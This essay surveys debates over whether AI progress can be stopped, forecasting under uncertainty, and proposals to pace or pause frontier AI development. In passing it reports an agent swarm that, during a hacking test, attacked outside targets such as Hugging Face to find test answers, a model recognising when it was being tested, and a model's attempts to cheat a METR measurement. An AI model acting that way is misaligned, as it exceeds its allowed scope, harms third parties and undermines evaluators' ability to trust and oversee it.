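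Peter Barnett sorts these developments by how easily governments could undo them. He rates better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult. He thinks governments could reverse the political influence of AI companies or a state's refusal to accept inspections. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in them to let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Soviet leaders accepted these inspections even though they cheated on a different weapons treaty that had none.

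The distinction between recalling old AI systems and stopping new ones would also weaken if people could download a model that does AI research as well as the best humans. They could use it to find better methods, so controls on human researchers would matter much less. Releasing one such model could therefore make later progress very hard to stop. This is a reason to think that progress may become unstoppable, but not that it already is, since a downloaded chatbot can't build its own successor.

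### Inevitability as a forecast

"It can't be stopped" is a forecast of what people will do over decades, so it has to meet the same standards as any other long-range forecast. Someone judging it would need to know what "it" is, by what date it will exist, how probable that is, and which attempts to stop it the forecast covers. For example, someone could give a 70% chance that AI will be able to do every job by 2060 even if the United States and China jointly ban large training runs from 2028. People could debate that probability and, if the ban happened, compare the forecast with the outcome.

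Mechanize gives neither a date nor a probability, so if full automation hasn't happened by 2100, its founders can say that barriers have delayed it. Bostrom sets no deadline either, but he calls his claim a conjecture and states its conditions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is easier to assess. It concludes that regulation probably won't block AI-driven explosive economic growth for several decades, though it could. It also acknowledges that there is little historical record of regulating technologies this powerful, because hardly any have existed. Forecasters have no better reference class for whether governments could prevent AGI than for when it will arrive.

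An outcome can be easier to predict than its timing. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess, but who will surely have arrived after five. We can predict her arrival because we know where she is going and that she wants to get there, and the equivalent points are in dispute for AI.

Like other AI forecasts, a claim that progress is inevitable can help make itself true. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. Similarly, a senator who thinks a pause is impossible won't write a law for one, and the absence of a law will then look like evidence that he was right.

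If AI progress can't be predicted, nobody can be certain that it will continue whatever people do. Calling AGI inevitable means giving it a probability of 100%, which leaves no room for error, unlike a forecast of a 50% chance by 2040.

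## Preparing or slowing when the date is uncertain

Not knowing when advanced AI will arrive is a reason to prepare early, but it can equally be a reason to slow progress and gain time. Even if people can't stop AI progress, they may still be able to delay it, as they have delayed other technologies. People who believe that nobody can predict or stop AI progress often conclude that society should prepare for advanced AI instead of trying to slow it down. Neither belief supports that conclusion unless they also show that slowing would fail or do more harm than good.

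Preparing means making society better able to cope with advanced AI whenever it comes, for example by training officials to test AI systems. Slowing means delaying it. A pause would temporarily stop the development of more powerful AI. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as choosing the speed of development, going faster when safeguards are adequate and slower when they aren't.

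### Preparing for a range of dates

In a study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of asking when AGI will arrive. Some policies would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different method. These include hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems and setting up forums for international talks. Other policies depend on the date. Officials who impose strict safety rules in the near term are assuming that little time is left, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that there is plenty. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in.

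They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI can do, even if no one is selling it yet, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should stay steady whatever the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for workers can wait until job losses or falling wages show up in the data, but governments have to start building retraining programmes and expanding unemployment insurance before then, because both take years.

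Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted that anyone can usefully estimate the risk of extinction from AI, make a related case for resilience in a 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology". Resilience is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so restricting the model does little to prevent fraud. Email filters and secure browsers work better, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such defences to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, a policy that a single leak could defeat. Better defences are also worth having under almost any forecast.

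Preparing also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems, and that premature rules may discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. A common argument for preparing is that being caught unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. They warn that this argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of spending.

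Sarma and colleagues' advice is least helpful if AGI comes very soon. Some company leaders expect human-level AI by 2029 at the latest, and many of the preparations would take longer than that. The researchers conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly. Someone else could conclude from the same facts that governments should try to get more time.

### Harm that comes too fast or can't be undone

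Resilience works best when a first failure is small enough to learn from and defenders have time to respond. Engineered viruses may not meet these conditions. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, note that AI models can already design working viral genomes. Protective equipment takes time to develop and distribute, so faster AI improvement leaves defenders less time to prepare. Resilience also can't help after human extinction, however unlikely that is, because nobody would be left to recover.

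The same problem affects the safety of AI systems themselves. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of AI won't be catastrophic. AI can do much of that safety research, but the amount of time it has still matters.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive came to support slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during an internal test of their hacking skills, attacked outside targets without being asked to. The targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the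 agents had concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

The incident did little damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He attaches no probability to this forecast. He also thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend the time on safety.

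### Three proposals

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026 and signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that this option was needed partly because nobody can predict exactly how much automated research will speed up AI.

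Some signatories doubt that anyone should ever use the option. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed anyway, preferring a planned response to a panicked one.

On 30 November Amodei went further and outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises his five proposals:

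- Companies would assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

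In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He has personal experience of the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

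The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, wants a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030, when it would have arrived without the deal, according to the scenario's announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026). They call the deal a recommendation, not a prediction, and want something like it soon because they don't know how much time is left.

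Their forecast has since moved earlier, and they now want a pause before any deal. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

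Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. American companies might manage it without China if it takes one or two years of extra work, but they can't if it takes ten.

### Regulatory capture and falling behind

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes Sacks as arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb but developers of small custom models can't. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that brings in $50 billion.

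This objection to applying the same rules to everyone is sound, but lawmakers can address much of it by exempting small developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, whose audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources. An exemption still carries a risk, because people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

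Trump made nearly the opposite objection. In September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules could hurt large companies and hurt small ones even more, but critics who say the same rule would both ruin the large companies and give them a secret advantage need to explain how.

Sacks's suspicion of the companies' motives is better supported. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Karpf also thinks that regulation can change where a technology goes and that an unrestrained race is the worst option. His objection is therefore to letting the industry police itself, which is a reason for governments to set the pace.

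Falling behind China is a more serious risk. If the United States were six months ahead and China kept working at full speed, American companies would lose the lead after a year at half speed, or after two and a half years at 80% speed. In practice the lead might last longer, because a slower leader gives its rivals less to copy.

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the American lead in research matters less than its lead in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, an advantage that would take years to erase. Companies could limit how much of it they use for research and keep using the rest to run AI throughout the economy. Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety, and asks only whether the country can do it and keep its lead. The argument is persuasive for a slowdown of a year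 or two, but over a decade China could build more chips, which is why Lifland wants an agreement.

Racing might not protect the lead either. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

An agreement would remove the problem if both sides kept to it. Semafor likens the politics of *AI 2040* to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside greed and self-interest. A recommendation is worth little if nobody will follow it, so calling the plan a recommendation doesn't fully answer this criticism. The case for seeking an agreement would be stronger if the attempt required little sacrifice and produced something useful even without a deal, such as ways to check what the other side is training.

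Leicht's objection, that nobody has settled what pacing would involve or how to enforce it, applies to all the milder proposals. Without those details, supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver, and opponents can attack rules that nobody wants. He expects governments to try pacing eventually, and fears they will adopt a bad version if nobody has worked out a good one.

### When the forecast changes the decision

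An example with invented figures shows how much the date matters to the choice. Suppose AGI may arrive early, before society would have adapted without special effort, and that an early arrival would cause a loss of 50. A later arrival would cause no loss. Preparing means giving up 2 and cuts the loss from an early arrival to 20. Slowing as well means giving up another 10 and cuts that loss from 20 to 5.

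If p is the probability of an early arrival, preparing saves 30p on average. It is worth its cost of 2 when p is above 2/30, or about 7%. Slowing saves a further 15p, so at a cost of 10 it is worthwhile only when p is above 10/15, or about 67%. If slowing costs 3 instead, the threshold falls to 3/15, or 20%. The table gives the average total cost of each policy.

| Probability of early arrival | Do nothing | Prepare | Prepare and slow, if slowing costs 10 | Prepare and slow, if slowing costs 3 |
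|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 3 | 12.25 | 5.25 |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 15 | 8 | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 12 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

A better forecast helps only if it could move p across a threshold. Raising p from 30% to 50% is a big change of mind about AI, but it changes no decision in the table. Raising p from 15% to 25% changes the decision if the loss from slowing is 3, but not if it is 10.

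Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. If "early" means before 2030 and slowing costs 10, both groups should prepare but not slow, although 65% is very close to the threshold for slowing. If slowing costs 3, both groups should prepare and slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, should at most prepare. The first two groups' different forecasts therefore lead to the same policy at either cost, but the experts' later dates lead to a different policy when slowing costs 3.

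It is often more useful to find out what people would lose from a slowdown, which depends on its form. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, stresses that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using today's. Such a slowdown would delay future cures, but not the benefits still to come from existing AI.

The example leaves out the case that most worries supporters of a pause. If slowing prevented a loss of 1,500 instead of 15, it would be worth giving up 10 to slow down whenever the chance of an early arrival was above 0.7%. Slowing would then be justified under almost any forecast, and the argument would be about whether the loss is a real risk and whether slowing would prevent it. Forecasters disagree widely about the first question. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times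 as high as superforecasters did.

### Collingridge's dilemma and triggers

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling new technology. People could easily change a technology's course while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. For example, nobody planning roads for the first cars could have foreseen what traffic would do to cities, and the effects were hard to undo once people had moved to suburbs they could reach only by car.

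Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, but slowing down has also become harder because so much money now depends on the next model.

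People can try to escape the dilemma by setting a trigger, which means agreeing in advance, while agreement is still easy, on what evidence should make them act later. The policy then depends on what AI turns out to do, so nobody has to predict the date.

Extending the earlier example shows the value of a trigger for slowing. Suppose the chance of an early arrival is equally likely to be 10% or 60%, and next year's evidence will show which. Suppose also that spending 1 now on monitoring tools would reduce the cost of slowing from 10 to 3. Without the tools, preparing costs 9 on average, and slowing would be no better. Buying the tools and slowing at once costs 7.75 on average. Buying them and slowing only if the chance turns out to be 60% costs 7, the lowest of these.

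Waiting gives the lowest average loss only if slowing works just as well next year. If slowing next year cut the loss to 10 instead of 5, waiting for the trigger would give an average loss of 8.5, and slowing at once would be better. Supporters of an immediate pause think slowing will work less well later, because an AI that speeds up its own development could leave little time between the warning and the harm.

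Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and policy changed little. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI crosses one.

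The evidence from 2026 supports this warning. AI writes most of Anthropic's code, but coding is only part of research, so people could still dispute whether AI has automated more than half of the research. Whether an automatic rule is triggered could also depend on a technicality. If governments had agreed to act when METR measured a model's time horizon at 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered the rule or fallen far short of it, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

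A trigger that only requires people to reconsider has the opposite weakness, because they can reconsider and then do nothing. The Frontier Act would go further and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk". That standard would be hard to apply, because deciding that a catastrophe is imminent requires a forecast, and the trigger was meant to avoid relying on forecasts.

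Companies' own triggers are weaker still, because companies can change them. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told the company that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. The company's safety framework also lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

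Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose combining preparing with slowing. Governments would first define when automated AI research becomes severely risky. If it reached that point, governments would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Until then, governments would require companies to disclose more, hire experts who can understand those disclosures, and develop technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

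Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They recommend these steps partly because most would be useful even if automated research proved harmless, and partly because their form of pacing would be impossible without them. Even a government that never expects to slow AI down could agree to nearly all of the steps, and a government that expects to do so next year would have to start with them and might not finish in time.
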